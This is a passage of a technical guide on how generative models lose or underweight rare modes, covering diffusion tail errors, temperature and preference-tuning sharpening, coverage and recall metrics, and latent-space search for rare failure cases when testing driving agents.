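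At each step, a diffusion model relies on the score, which is the direction and steepness of the fastest rise in the logarithm of the data's probability density. A network estimates the score from training examples with added noise. The estimate can be poor where examples are scarce, and the sampler carries its errors from one step into the next.

*Beyond Linear Diffusions* (Dharmakeerthi, Wong and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for models that generate an output under a given condition, the forward KL is at most proportional to the squared score error summed over the denoising process. The bound applies to each condition separately, so an accurate score for daytime traffic doesn't guarantee an accurate output for pedestrians with bicycles at night. Because it's only an upper bound, a large score error doesn't necessarily cause a large error in the output.

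In two experiments, a standard diffusion model failed to reproduce the right spread of an output Y when the condition X was extreme. In the first, X followed a heavy-tailed distribution and Y was 10/X plus random noise. In the second, X and Y were correlated Gaussian variables. A tester who prompts a generator for a rare condition faces the same risk. For example, every picture may show a pedestrian with a bicycle, as requested, but the positions and speeds across the pictures may follow the wrong distribution.

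#### The October 2026 measurement

In *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) measured the tail error directly. They trained a diffusion model on a mixture of seven Gaussian clusters in two dimensions, so they could calculate every true probability. The rare event was a first coordinate at or above a threshold. They drew about 216 million samples from the model and counted how many reached each threshold.

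| Threshold | True probability | Model's probability | Model divided by truth |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 6.88 × 10⁻³ | 7.13 × 10⁻³ | 1.037 |
| 8 | 1.28 × 10⁻³ | 1.38 × 10⁻³ | 1.081 |
| 9 | 1.62 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.87 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.153 |
| 10 | 1.40 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.229 |

The error grew steadily as the event became rarer, and it was too large to be due to chance, since the relative standard error was at most 1.64%. But the model gave the tail too much probability. For someone searching for failures, an excess of 23% is harmless and even slightly helpful. It would bias an estimate of the failure rate, though it is far smaller than the hundredfold loss in the running example.

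Subedi and colleagues also explain how the errors build up. If s is the true score and Δs is the network's error, the error in the logarithm of the model's density at a point is

−∫ ½ β(t) [∇·Δs + s·Δs] dt,

taken along the path that connects the point to its starting noise, where β(t) sets the amount of noise at time t. The second term multiplies the network's error by the true score, which is usually large far from the bulk of the data. An error of a given size can therefore matter more in the tail, and nothing in the formula fixes its sign. When they calculated the tail ratios from this formula, they got 1.075 to 1.267, within about 7% of the counted values, which points to the score as the main source of the error.

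Subedi and colleagues drew fresh training examples at every step, about 164 million in all, so even the rarest event appeared about 2,300 times. This gave their model an advantage over a generator trained on a fixed set of driving records, which has far fewer examples of its rare modes. The result shows that a diffusion model can misjudge a tail even with plentiful data, but we can't use it to predict the size or direction of the error for images or traffic scenes.

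DireSMC was developed mainly to reach rare events faster. It starts many samples from noise and pushes each one towards the event during denoising. It keeps a weight for each sample to correct for the push, copies samples with large weights and discards those with small ones. The final weights give an estimate of how often the event would occur without the push.

Researchers used a rare-event sampling method on a diffusion model of the climate to estimate the probability of a July that is both extremely hot and extremely dry in the Pacific Northwest. For an event with a probability of 1.39 × 10⁻⁵, the method was 1,413 times as efficient as plain sampling, and its estimate was within about 4% of a reference value computed from about ten million plain samples of the same model. The method finds rare events and estimates their probability under the model, so it can't correct a tail that the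 model has learned wrongly.

Subedi and colleagues found that the error from using a finite number of denoising steps also grew with rarity, and shrank roughly in proportion as they used more steps. A tester who uses fewer steps to save time may therefore change the rare cases more than the common ones.

### Sharpening after training

Even when a generator has learned a mode's frequency correctly, tuning and sampling choices can make it underweight that mode. Users usually want typical outputs, and most settings that favor typical outputs make rare ones less frequent.

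Temperature is the simplest example. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, so with one mode at 99% and another at 1%, the rare mode falls to

0.01² / (0.99² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.01%.

A temperature below 1 shrinks rarer modes by a larger factor. If the bicycle mode competes with a single common mode, a temperature of 0.5 lowers its probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million. A temperature of about 0.67 lowers it to 1 in a million, the hundredfold loss in the running example. The loss would be smaller if the remaining probability were spread over many modes.

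Some sampling rules for language models reduce the probability of some words to zero, which temperature alone does only when it is set to zero. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most likely next words that together reach a chosen share of the probability, such as 95%. A word with a probability of 1% can fall outside that group, and the generator then cannot produce any scene that requires that word at that point.

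Guidance has a similar effect in diffusion models that take a prompt. In its idealised form, it multiplies an image's probability by p^w, where p is the probability that the image matches the prompt and w is the guidance strength. Suppose the prompt asks for a pedestrian, and the model assigns p = 0.99 to a clearly visible one and p = 0.5 to one half-hidden behind a bicycle. Raising w from 1 to 5 makes the half-hidden pedestrian about 15 times rarer relative to the visible one, though it is probably the more useful test case. In generators with a compact latent code, truncation similarly makes outputs more typical but less varied.

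#### Preference tuning and language models

Developers usually tune language models on people's preferences between answers. People tend to favour familiar text, which is called typicality bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) traces the resulting loss of variety to the preference data as well as the algorithm. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues identified this bias as a root cause of mode collapse, in which a model's outputs narrow to a few typical ones.

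A short calculation connects the bias to temperature. Preference tuning commonly maximises a reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(reward/β).

If typicality bias adds α times the logarithm of the original probability to the reward, the tuned model raises the original probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, this squares the probabilities, as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does. Outputs can therefore be sharpened even if the user leaves the temperature at 1.

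*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports measurements by Liu that fit this account. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, preserved diversity, but direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, reduced it. After alignment, for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, every answer a model gave had the same meaning. Liu traced the collapse to the learned distribution, not the sampling method.

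Those figures may overstate the problem for testers, because many factual questions have one right answer that a good model should give every time, whereas a request for a dangerous traffic scene has thousands of good answers. But fiction is open-ended too, and models still often repeat the same choices there. Gemma, for instance, is known for calling its characters "Elara". A tester should expect similar repetition in junctions, weather and pedestrians.

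Asking a model to choose at random doesn't solve this. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on choices that have no right answer. Most of them systematically preferred the option labelled C, whatever it contained, and when the options were "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", they tended to choose "Maybe". A tester who lets such a model pick the time of day or the weather for each scene will get a skewed set. Using an ordinary random number generator is safer.

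*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends asking the model for several answers with a probability for each, then sampling from that list. This may bring out scenes that the model would rarely write first. But the model generates the probabilities too, so they need not match how often the scenes occur on real roads.

Narrowing may also have causes other than preference tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) fitted 10,000 small language models to samples from an artificial language whose true probabilities were known. In an experiment where the models started from a concentrated distribution, most ended up less varied than the language, and only those with the least data ended up more varied. The paper describes this starting point as arguably unrealistic for training from scratch, but it could resemble adapting an existing model to new data.

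None of these experiments measured traffic scenes or other test cases for agents. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), which examines how mode collapse affects rarer poetic forms, notes that large-scale studies of the problem are rare. The direction of the effect is fairly well supported for tuned language models, but a team would have to measure the size of the effect on its own prompts.

### Likely losses by model family

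| Generator | Likely losses | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Any family | Drops modes that the data don't contain | Fewer than about three expected examples; records from only a few drives or places |
| GAN | Drops isolated modes, sometimes whole classes of object; underweights heavy tails | Small training batches; strong limits on steepness; convincing outputs that resemble one another |
| VAE | Underweights modes with few examples; underweights heavy tails | Half-formed objects between two kinds of case; extremes much milder than in the records |
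| Normalising flow | Cannot separate modes completely; may underweight isolated ones | Implausible cases that bridge two modes |
| Diffusion model | Gives rare modes the wrong weight, possibly too much; underweights atypical cases under strong guidance | Rare-event frequencies that change with the number of steps; few training examples of the requested condition |
| Language model without preference tuning | Underweights rare modes at low temperature; drops some under top-p sampling | Temperature below 1; a cut-off on unlikely words |
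| Preference-tuned language model | Underweights atypical scenes, sometimes so heavily that it practically drops them | The same places, people and events in answers to separate requests; uneven choices between equivalent options |

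## Measuring what a generator leaves out

A generator's type helps a team guess which rare modes it has lost, but the loss also depends on the training data, the settings and chance, so the team has to compare the generator's outputs with real cases. General scores such as recall and coverage compare the two sets as a whole. They can show that a generator has lost a large part of the data, but they barely change when it loses a mode as rare as the pedestrian with a bicycle. To find that loss, the team needs tests aimed at particular rare cases.

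### Recall and coverage

Recall and coverage both require a way to measure distance between cases. For images, testers usually pass each picture through a pretrained network that turns it into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar pictures get similar lists. The distance between two pictures is then the distance between their embeddings.

Each case also has a neighbourhood, a ball that reaches as far as its kth nearest neighbour in its own set (real or generated). Let d(x) be the radius of that ball around case x, and let N be the number of real cases. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, give definitions that amount to the following:

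recall = (number of real cases r with |r − g| ≤ d(g) for at least one generated case g) / N

coverage = (number of real cases r with |r − g| ≤ d(r) for at least one generated case g) / N

The only difference is that recall uses the neighbourhoods of the generated cases and coverage uses those of the real ones.

In a small example with k set to 1, the cases are points on a line. The real cases are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the one at 10 stands for a rare mode. The generated cases are at 0.5, 1.2, 2.1, 2.9 and 3.4, so none is near 10.

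| Real case | Inside a generated case's neighbourhood? | Its own neighbourhood | Generated case inside it? |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | −1 to 1 | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | 0 to 2 | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | 1 to 3 | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | 2 to 4 | Yes |
| 10 | No | 3 to 17 | Yes, the one at 3.4 |

Recall is 4/5, which correctly reflects the missing mode. But coverage is 5/5 because the real case at 10 has no close neighbours, so its neighbourhood is wide enough to include a generated case 6.6 away.

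A bad output can similarly inflate recall. Suppose the generator also produces one nonsensical case at 16. Its nearest generated neighbour is 12.6 away, so its neighbourhood runs from 3.4 to 28.6 and includes the real case at 10, which raises recall to 5/5.

Wide neighbourhoods can inflate coverage on real photographs too. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, examined a normalising flow trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with k set to 5. Of 50,000 real photographs, 48,373 had no generated image in their neighbourhood, while four had more than 10,000 each. Those four were odd pictures: a mostly grey ship, a camouflaged cat, a horse that seems to have two legs, and a toy ship on a stand. When the researchers capped every neighbourhood's radius at the median, the number of photographs with any generated image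 nearby fell from 1,627 to 19, so nearly all of this generator's coverage had come from unusually wide neighbourhoods.

### The digit test and beta-recall

In *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2022), Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues tested how well standard scores detect a generator that is losing modes. They trained a GAN on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and generated 1,000 images of each digit. They then gave each image of the digits 1 to 9 a chosen probability of being replaced with another zero, so the total stayed at 10,000.

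Standard precision (the share of generated cases that fall in the region of the real data) and recall did not change until the deletion probability reached 100%. At 90%, about 100 images of each non-zero digit remained, enough to mark out the region where that digit lies. Recall depends only on that region, so it cannot measure underweighting.

Alaa and colleagues proposed beta-recall as an alternative. Take the smallest region that holds a share β of the generator's outputs, and let R(β) be the share of real cases inside it. Setting β to 1 gives ordinary recall. A perfect generator has R(β) = β for every β, and the integrated score measures the departure from that line:

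integrated beta-recall = 1 − 2 ∫₀¹ |R(β) − β| dβ.

With 90% deletion, about 91% of the generated images are zeros. If the images of each digit are about equally spread out, the smallest region that holds 91% of the outputs contains only zeros. Only 10% of the real images are zeros, so R(0.91) is about 0.10 instead of 0.91. In the experiment, integrated beta-recall fell as deletion increased, while the corresponding realism score stayed level.

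Beta-recall therefore responds to underweighting, but each digit was a large mode, with a tenth of the data. Underweighting only the bicycle mode changes R(β) by at most 0.0001, so the integrated score stays above 0.9998.

### Why a rare mode escapes general scores

Suppose a team scores its generator against 10,000 real records held back from training. On average, one of those records is a bicycle case, and there may well be none. If the generator has dropped these cases, recall falls by about 0.0001. When recall is near 0.9, random variation in which records were held back typically shifts it by about 0.003, thirty times as much.

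Coverage may not fall at all. Suppose the held-out set contains exactly one bicycle case, k is 5, and the team generates as many cases as it has records. Suppose also that the generator has dropped the bicycle mode but reproduces everything else perfectly. All the other cases, real and generated, then come from the same distribution, so each of the bicycle case's nearest neighbours is equally likely to be real or generated. The bicycle case counts as uncovered only if its five nearest neighbours are all real, which has a probability of

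(1/2)⁵ ≈ 3%.

The rare case counts as covered 97% of the time, although the generator cannot produce anything like it. The figure is also 97% for a perfect generator, so dropping the mode does not change coverage on average.

More generally, if a mode has k or fewer held-out examples, each example's neighbourhood must reach outside the mode to include k neighbours. With k = 5, the team would need at least six bicycle cases, which would take about 60,000 records to collect. The usual estimate of beta-recall has the same weakness, because Alaa and colleagues also count a real case as covered when a generated case falls inside its neighbourhood.

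### Sanity checks on the scores

Räisä and colleagues tested six of these scores on artificial data for which they knew how a good score should behave. In two checks, the real data form ten equally common clusters and the generator gradually loses nine of them. One check removes the nine clusters one at a time, and the other shrinks them all together. To pass, a score has to fall by at least 0.2 overall, and by at least 0.1 at a set point along the way, in all three dimensions tested (1, 8 and 64).

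Salvy and colleagues answered with a new score, Clipped Coverage. It counts how many generated cases lie in each real case's neighbourhood, instead of asking only whether there is one. If nᵢ is that number for real case i, the raw score is

(1/N) Σ min(nᵢ / k, 1).

The cap at 1 stops a crowded neighbourhood from making up for an empty one. Salvy and colleagues then rescale the result so it falls linearly as noise replaces good samples. A score of 0.4 means the generated set covers the data as well as a mixture of 40% real samples and 60% noise.

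The table gives the results of the two mode-dropping checks, then the number of passes across all 30 criteria. Probabilistic recall is a version of recall that uses an estimated probability for each real case instead of a yes-or-no answer.

| Score | Clusters removed one at a time | Nine clusters shrunk together | Criteria passed, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Recall | Pass | Fail | 9 |
| Coverage | Pass | Pass | 13 |
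| Integrated beta-recall | Fail | Fail | 9 |
| Probabilistic recall | Pass | Pass | 10 |
| Clipped Coverage | Pass | Pass | 14 |

Integrated beta-recall failed both checks despite its good result on digits. The digit test used a single data set, whereas these checks required the score to fall clearly at three different numbers of dimensions. The result on digits may therefore not carry over to a team's own data.

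All six of the older scores failed when the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension and matched in many others. Räisä and colleagues suspect that the matching dimensions outweigh the difference when a score relies on ordinary distance. This could matter for the bicycle mode, because a pedestrian pushing a bicycle may differ from other pedestrians in only a few features. The scores also changed with the number of cases, often even at around 10,000, so a team should compare generators only on sets of the same size.

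Räisä and colleagues conclude that practitioners cannot use any existing score to judge whether a generator is good, as opposed to better than another one. Where mode dropping matters, the only measure of variety they recommend is probabilistic recall. They answer the objection that artificial data are unrealistic by arguing that a score that fails on simple data is unlikely to work on complicated data. They also accept that an imperfect score can be useful to someone who knows its flaws.

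Clipped Coverage addresses part of this criticism, but it still fails 16 of the 30 criteria. Salvy and colleagues dispute four of those failures. Two are near misses, with scores of 0.947 and 0.941 against a required 0.95. The other two come from a check in which the generator adds invented modes, which they argue should lower a score based on density. The 12 undisputed failures include those for a difference in a single dimension, a difference in spread, and changes in sample size.

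Passing the mode-dropping checks is also weak evidence about rare modes, because the nine lost clusters make up 90% of the data. Salvy and colleagues ran a harder test with about 20,000 real images from eight CIFAR-10 classes. They added a few truck images to the real set only, and Clipped Coverage fell as the number of trucks grew.

They report that the score was sensitive even when trucks made up 0.00125% of the real set. That would be a quarter of one picture, so the printed figure can't be right. They may have meant the fraction 0.00125, which is 0.125%, or 25 trucks. By the symmetry argument above, a single truck shouldn't lower the score on average. Even a real fall shows up only because the experimenters compared the same data with and without trucks, and a team with one score for one generator has no such comparison. The best generators scored only about 0.4 out of 1 on CIFAR-10,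 and a loss of 0.0001 could easily go unnoticed within the remaining 0.6.

Clipped Coverage can rise even as a generator's outputs become less varied. When Salvy and colleagues applied moderate truncation to a GAN that generates images of bedrooms, the score rose because more outputs fell in dense regions that the generator had barely covered before. The score fell only under stronger truncation, when many real bedroom images lost all their coverage. Guidance similarly raised a diffusion model's score. A team that tuned truncation or guidance to maximise this score could end up generating fewer rare test cases.

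### Counting named cases

A more direct test is to name a rare case and count how often it occurs in real and generated data. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) did this for whole scenes. They used a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 kinds of object, to compare the average area each kind took up in 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones.

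They studied three GANs trained on photographs of bedrooms, and a second version of one of them, Progressive GAN, trained on churches.

| Generator | Training images | Objects it produced too little of |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | Bedrooms | Beds, curtains, cushions |
| Progressive GAN | Bedrooms | People, cushions, carpets, lamps, several types of furniture |
| StyleGAN | Bedrooms | Doors, wardrobes, people |
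| Progressive GAN | Churches | People, cars, fences |

They also combined the differences into one number, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance. If μ is the average area of each object class, Σ is the covariance of those areas, and the subscripts g and t stand for generated and training images, the distance is

|μ_g − μ_t|² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½).

The Fréchet Segmentation Distance between generated and real bedroom images was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. The newer generators matched the real bedrooms better, but even StyleGAN's images showed too few people. As a control, Bau and colleagues compared two random samples of real bedrooms and found only small differences, so sampling error doesn't explain the missing objects.

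Bau and colleagues concentrated on the most common object classes because most classes are absent from most images. Testers who care about a rare mode need larger samples. A mode of frequency p has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3/p draws, which is 30,000 draws for the bicycle mode. A generator that makes the mode a hundred times too rarely would have a 97% chance of producing none in that many draws. Testers don't have to run the agent on these cases. At the speeds that Maryam and colleagues measured for large photographs, generating them would take about ten minutes with the GAN and 16 hours with the diffusion model.

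The real frequency also needs checking. If a team finds ten bicycle cases in 100,000 independent records, the true rate could plausibly be between about 5 and 18 per 100,000.

False alarms from the detector can easily hide the difference. Suppose it wrongly reports a bicycle in one image out of 1,000, and the team runs it on 100,000 real and 100,000 generated images. It would flag about 110 real images and 100 generated ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But a person could check all 210 flagged images in an afternoon and find that about ten of the real ones, and probably none of the generated ones, show a pedestrian with a bicycle. The team should first run the detector on known bicycle cases to see whether it misses them at night.

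The same method works for events. In traffic data, a team can count sudden lane changes or very short gaps between vehicles by applying a fixed rule to the recorded and generated trajectories. With a language model, the team can count how often a named place, object or type of accident appears in the generated text.

### Reconstructing held-out cases

When a mode's count is zero, the team can take a real case of that mode and search for a latent code that reproduces it. This helps distinguish a dropped mode from an underweighted one.

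Bau and colleagues used reconstruction to see what happened to the missing objects. Searching for a code directly failed on Progressive GAN, because the search kept getting stuck in poor solutions. They therefore split the generator into early and late layers and tried to reproduce each photograph using the late layers alone, in four steps:

1. Train a second network that takes an image and estimates the latent code that produced it.
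2. Pass the estimated code through the generator's early layers.
3. Make small adjustments to the output of each early layer until the late layers produce an image as close as possible to the photograph.
4. Compare the objects in the photograph with those in the reconstruction.

The late layers can produce everything the whole generator can, and possibly more, so if they can't produce an object, the whole generator can't either.

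The generators left objects out of the reconstructions and filled the space, without blur or distortion, as if the objects had never been there. Large human figures were missing, as were the parallel bars of a fence.

A failed reconstruction could also mean that the search was poor. Bau and colleagues tested for this by running the method on 100 images generated by the GAN, and it reproduced them almost perfectly. This makes a poor search less likely but doesn't rule it out, since real photographs may be harder to reconstruct than generated ones. They also penalised large adjustments to the early layers. With a weaker penalty, the late layers might have been able to draw some of the missing objects. For a small generator, a solver can determine whether the generator can produce a given image, as in a recall measure developed for images of runways.

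Reconstructing a case with the late layers alone doesn't show that the whole generator can produce it. Even when a team finds a full latent code, the code may be so unusual that random sampling would practically never draw it. For example, if a code consists of 128 independent standard normal numbers, its length is nearly always between 9 and 13.5. A bicycle case that needs a code of length 20 is within the generator's support but enormously underweighted. A code of ordinary length doesn't show that the case is adequately weighted, because the region of codes that produce it may be tiny.

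VAEs come with an encoder that assigns a code to any case, which makes the search quicker. But the generator may not be able to reproduce the case from its code. *A Deep Generative Learning Approach for Two-Stage Adaptive Robust Optimization* (Brenner, Khorramfar and colleagues, 2024) searches a VAE for conditions that would make a planned power system expensive to run. It limits the search to a region that contains the codes of a chosen share of held-out records. The code for a record of a pedestrian with a bicycle could fall inside such a region even if the VAE decoded it as a pedestrian with empty hands, so the team has to decode each code and look at the result.

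The real cases should come from outside the training data, since a generator can reproduce cases it has memorised. In a 2020 competition to produce artificial intensive-care records, the winning entry simply added random noise to real records. Alaa and colleagues found that it did well on precision and recall but was among the entries that copied the most.

### What we know about recent diffusion models

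Bau and colleagues studied GANs from 2019 and earlier. It's unclear whether recent diffusion models leave out whole objects in the same way, because comparisons of them tend to use general scores. Studies using such scores have reached different conclusions about whether diffusion models cover more of the data than GANs do. On CIFAR-10, Alaa and colleagues found that StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN, had a higher integrated beta-recall than an early diffusion model, which scored 0.501. But Salvy and colleagues found that diffusion models did better than GANs on all four of their image data sets. The two studies used different scores and embeddings, and mostly different models.

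Subedi and colleagues counted a diffusion model's rare events, but in a two-dimensional toy problem, so a team that uses a diffusion model of street scenes will have to count that model's rare cases itself.

### Estimating variety from duplicates

Another test uses the birthday paradox, the fact that among only 23 people there is about a 50% chance that two share a birthday. If a generator can produce only a limited number of distinct outputs, duplicates will turn up in surprisingly small batches. With S equally likely outputs and a batch of n, the chance of at least one duplicate is about

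1 − e^(−n(n − 1) / (2S)).

To apply the test, a team generates a batch, has a program pick out the most similar pairs, and asks a person whether any pair is essentially the same case. It repeats this with many batches and finds the batch size at which half of them contain a duplicate. Setting the formula to 50% then gives

S ≈ n(n − 1) / 1.386.

If half of the batches of 400 contain a duplicate, the generator behaves as if it had about 115,000 distinct outputs.

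The test's estimate can be far smaller than the true support, because common outputs cause most of the duplicates. If half of a generator's probability lies on 1,000 outputs and the other half is spread over a billion, the test would give an estimate of about 4,000 distinct outputs. The test also doesn't identify what is missing. The bicycle mode adds almost no duplicates, whether the generator keeps it or drops it.

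The test is more useful inside a rare mode. If the team can prompt its generator for pedestrians with bicycles at night, it can look for duplicates among those scenes alone. If half of the batches of 20 contain a duplicate, the generator can produce roughly 270 distinct scenes of this kind. A search that tests 10,000 of them would then mostly repeat itself, even though the number of bicycle cases looks adequate.

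### Comparing training checkpoints

How often a generator produces a rare case can also depend on when training stopped. Developers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training and usually use the last one. Zhao, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diachronic Sample Integration* that this is risky for tails. The tail has so little influence on training that random variation in the last steps can largely determine how the network reproduces it, so one checkpoint may cut the tail off while another may produce unrealistic extremes.

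Their method draws samples from several checkpoints and pools them. They apply it to financial risk, where the aim is to estimate how bad the worst few per cent of outcomes are. In their analysis, each checkpoint's error has a persistent part b, which all checkpoints share, and a part that varies from one to the next with variance σ². Leaving aside the error from drawing a finite number of samples, the squared error of the pooled estimate is proportional to

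b² + σ² / K′,

where K′ is the effective number of independent checkpoints. If K checkpoints are equally spaced and ρ(j) is the correlation between the errors of two that are j places apart,

K′ = K / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − j/K) ρ(j)),

with the sum running from j = 1 to K − 1. Suppose a team uses ten checkpoints and the correlation is 0.5 between neighbours, 0.25 between those two places apart, and so on. Then K′ is about 3.8, so the ten checkpoints are worth roughly four independent ones. Spacing them farther apart helps if it lowers the correlation.

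Zhao and colleagues report that pooling substantially reduced errors in the tail on both artificial data and high-frequency NASDAQ trading data. They didn't test images or traffic scenes. Their explanation should apply to other generators trained in a similar way, but each team has to measure how much its checkpoints differ.

A tester can check whether a rare case's frequency is stable by counting that case at several checkpoints. If each checkpoint produces the bicycle mode at the right rate, samples of 100,000 cases will contain about ten each, give or take three. Counts of 8, 12, 9, 13 and 10 would be consistent with a stable frequency. Counts of 0, 25, 1, 14 and 6 would mean the result depends heavily on which checkpoint the team chose.

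Agreement between checkpoints doesn't show that they are right. Pooling leaves b unchanged, and the checkpoints all share the same data and training objective. If the data contain no pedestrians with bicycles, every checkpoint will probably give a count of zero.

### An order of work

The following order puts the cheap tests first and uses the expensive ones only where they can change a decision.

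1. List the rare cases that matter, starting with the incidents and near misses the team has already sorted. Set aside real examples of each before training the generator. Split the data by drive or by place, not by frame.
2. Fix the temperature, truncation, guidance and number of denoising steps at the values that the failure search will use. Test the generator with those settings, and repeat the tests if they change.
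3. Compute Clipped Coverage or probabilistic recall on the held-out records. A poor result compared with another generator, on sets of the same size, is a reason to look for large losses. A good result is not evidence about rare modes.
4. Count each named case in at least 3/p generated cases, and have a person check everything that the detector flags.
5. Where the count is much too low, try to reconstruct the held-out examples. Run the same method on generated cases and on common real cases as controls. Good reconstructions from full latent codes suggest underweighting, and consistent failure suggests that the generator has dropped the mode.
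6. Where the count looks right, check for duplicates within the mode.
7. Repeat the counts at several widely spaced checkpoints if developers have kept them.
8. Record the real frequency, the generated frequency and the reconstruction result for every case on the list. Whoever judges the failure search will need these figures.

A learned simulator that also predicts what happens next needs separate tests of those predictions.

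These tests can reveal that a particular rare case is missing only if somebody has recorded or named it. Recall and coverage compare the generator's outputs with the records, so a case missing from both doesn't affect the score. To count how often a case appears in the outputs, someone must first name it, and the reconstruction test requires an example. The duplicate test requires neither, but it estimates only how many distinct outputs a generator can produce, not which cases are missing. If no one on the team has thought of a horse in the road and no camera has recorded one, none of these tests will show that the generator can't produce one.

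## Searching for failures inside a latent space

A generator that underweights a mode can still help testers find failures in it, because they can use a search to choose latent codes instead of drawing them at random. The search may reach the mode within a few hundred chosen codes, even if random sampling produces it only once in a million cases. This works only if some code produces the mode, and how well it works depends on how the search chooses codes.

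### Three ways to choose codes

The simplest search samples codes from the latent prior, the distribution that supplied the codes during training. An optimiser instead repeatedly changes codes to make the agent do worse, with or without a penalty for improbable codes.

Suppose one number in the latent code, z, controls how difficult a night scene is. z has a standard normal prior, and the generator generates a pedestrian pushing a bicycle only when z is above 4.75, which happens in about one in a million samples. As z rises from 0 to 4.75, the distance by which the car misses the pedestrian shrinks steadily from 5 metres to zero.

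At that rate, it takes about three million cases sampled from the prior to be fairly sure of getting a bicycle. An unrestricted optimiser can need far fewer. If it tries 25 random steps of typical size 0.1 in each round and keeps the best, z rises by about 0.2 a round, and the bicycle appears after about 24 rounds, or 600 cases.

With a penalty, the optimiser maximises

−(miss distance) − λz²/2,

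where z²/2 is minus the logarithm of the prior density, apart from a constant, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Raising z by 1 cuts the miss distance by about 1.05 metres, while the penalty's slope is λz, so the search stops at z = 1.05/λ. With λ = 0.5 it stops at 2.1, where the car still misses the pedestrian by 2.8 metres. About 2% of random draws lie beyond 2.1, so this search gets no farther than a hundred random cases usually would. It reaches the bicycle only if λ is about 0.22 or lower.

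If every scene stays easy until the bicycle appears, the score gives neither optimiser a direction, and both may do little better than chance.

If no value of z produces a bicycle, none of the three searches can find one. An optimiser will return the hardest case the generator can produce, perhaps a pedestrian with empty hands, and the agent may handle it well. Even a formal proof that the agent passes on every value of z would not cover cases with a bicycle.

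| Search | Underweighted mode | Mode that no code produces | Malformed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the prior | Reaches it as often as the generator produces it | Cannot reach it | As common as in the generator's ordinary output |
| Optimisation with a penalty | Reaches it if the score leads there and the penalty is weak enough | Cannot reach it | Few, if the penalty is strong |
| Unrestricted optimisation | Reaches it if the score leads there | Cannot reach it | Often many |

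### Malformed cases and the penalty

Unrestricted searches return malformed cases because training does little to control what distant codes produce. Even 100 million draws from the prior would have only about a 9% chance of including a value of z above 6, so nothing in training corrects what the network generates at z = 20. Duan, Dwyer and Yang point out in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that a neural network doesn't crash on a meaningless input. An image classifier labels it like any other image, so an optimiser can collect many "failures" that only reflect bad images.

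Studies disagree about whether searching a latent space produces realistic images. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* introduced SINVAD, a tool that searches a VAE's latent space, and reported that this space agrees well with people's idea of a realistic image. But Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) compared SINVAD and another older tool with their own in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, and found that the older two produced mainly corrupted or invalid images. Their five data sets ranged from handwritten digits to ImageNet photographs, which may explain part of the difference. Images can also be realistic near the centre of a latent space but unrealistic where an optimiser ends up.

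Duan and colleagues search for failures by encoding a real image, moving its code part of the way towards that of an image from another class, and replacing the result with the nearest entries in a learned list of codes. This makes implausible images less likely, but it also keeps the search near recorded cases.

When codes contain many numbers, a penalty based on prior density can also be too strict, because it pulls codes toward length zero, where the density is highest. Random codes of 128 numbers are practically never shorter than 9, so the penalty favours a region that random draws hardly ever reach and where outputs tend to be especially typical. Testers can avoid this by penalising departures from the usual length instead.

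### Truncation

Truncation also pulls codes towards the centre. If w is a code and w̄ is the average code, truncation replaces w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), where 0 < ψ ≤ 1.

A value of 1 leaves the code unchanged, and smaller values move it closer to the average.

Truncation reduces the probability of tail events by much more than the factor ψ. A standard normal number exceeds 3 with a probability of about 1.35 in 1,000. After truncation with ψ = 0.6, it exceeds 3 only if it was above 5 beforehand, which has a probability of about 2.9 in 10 million, making the event about 4,700 times rarer. In the invented example, the bicycle would appear about once in 800 trillion draws instead of once in a million, so the underweighted mode is in effect dropped for a tester who samples at random.

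Truncation needn't restrict an optimiser in the same way. If the optimiser may choose any w, it can cancel the truncation by picking one farther from the average. But if the tester limits how far w may lie from the average, truncation tightens that limit by the factor ψ.

Merabishvili and colleagues measured how truncation affects tests of image classifiers. They used StyleGAN2, a GAN that converts each random code into a second code, w, before generating the image. Because w doesn't follow a normal distribution, the figures above only illustrate the effect of truncation there.

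Their main method starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly and blends its code with one from a rival class. It searches for the smallest amount of blending that changes the label while keeping the image similar to the original. For each setting, people then judged which of 25 resulting images were still valid. The diversity column below gives the average perceptual difference between pairs of valid images.

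| Data set | ψ | Starting codes tried | Valid failures, out of 25 | Fault rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST (digits) | 1 (no truncation) | 504 | 11 | 2.18% | 0.194 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.8 | 461 | 16 | 3.47% | 0.215 |
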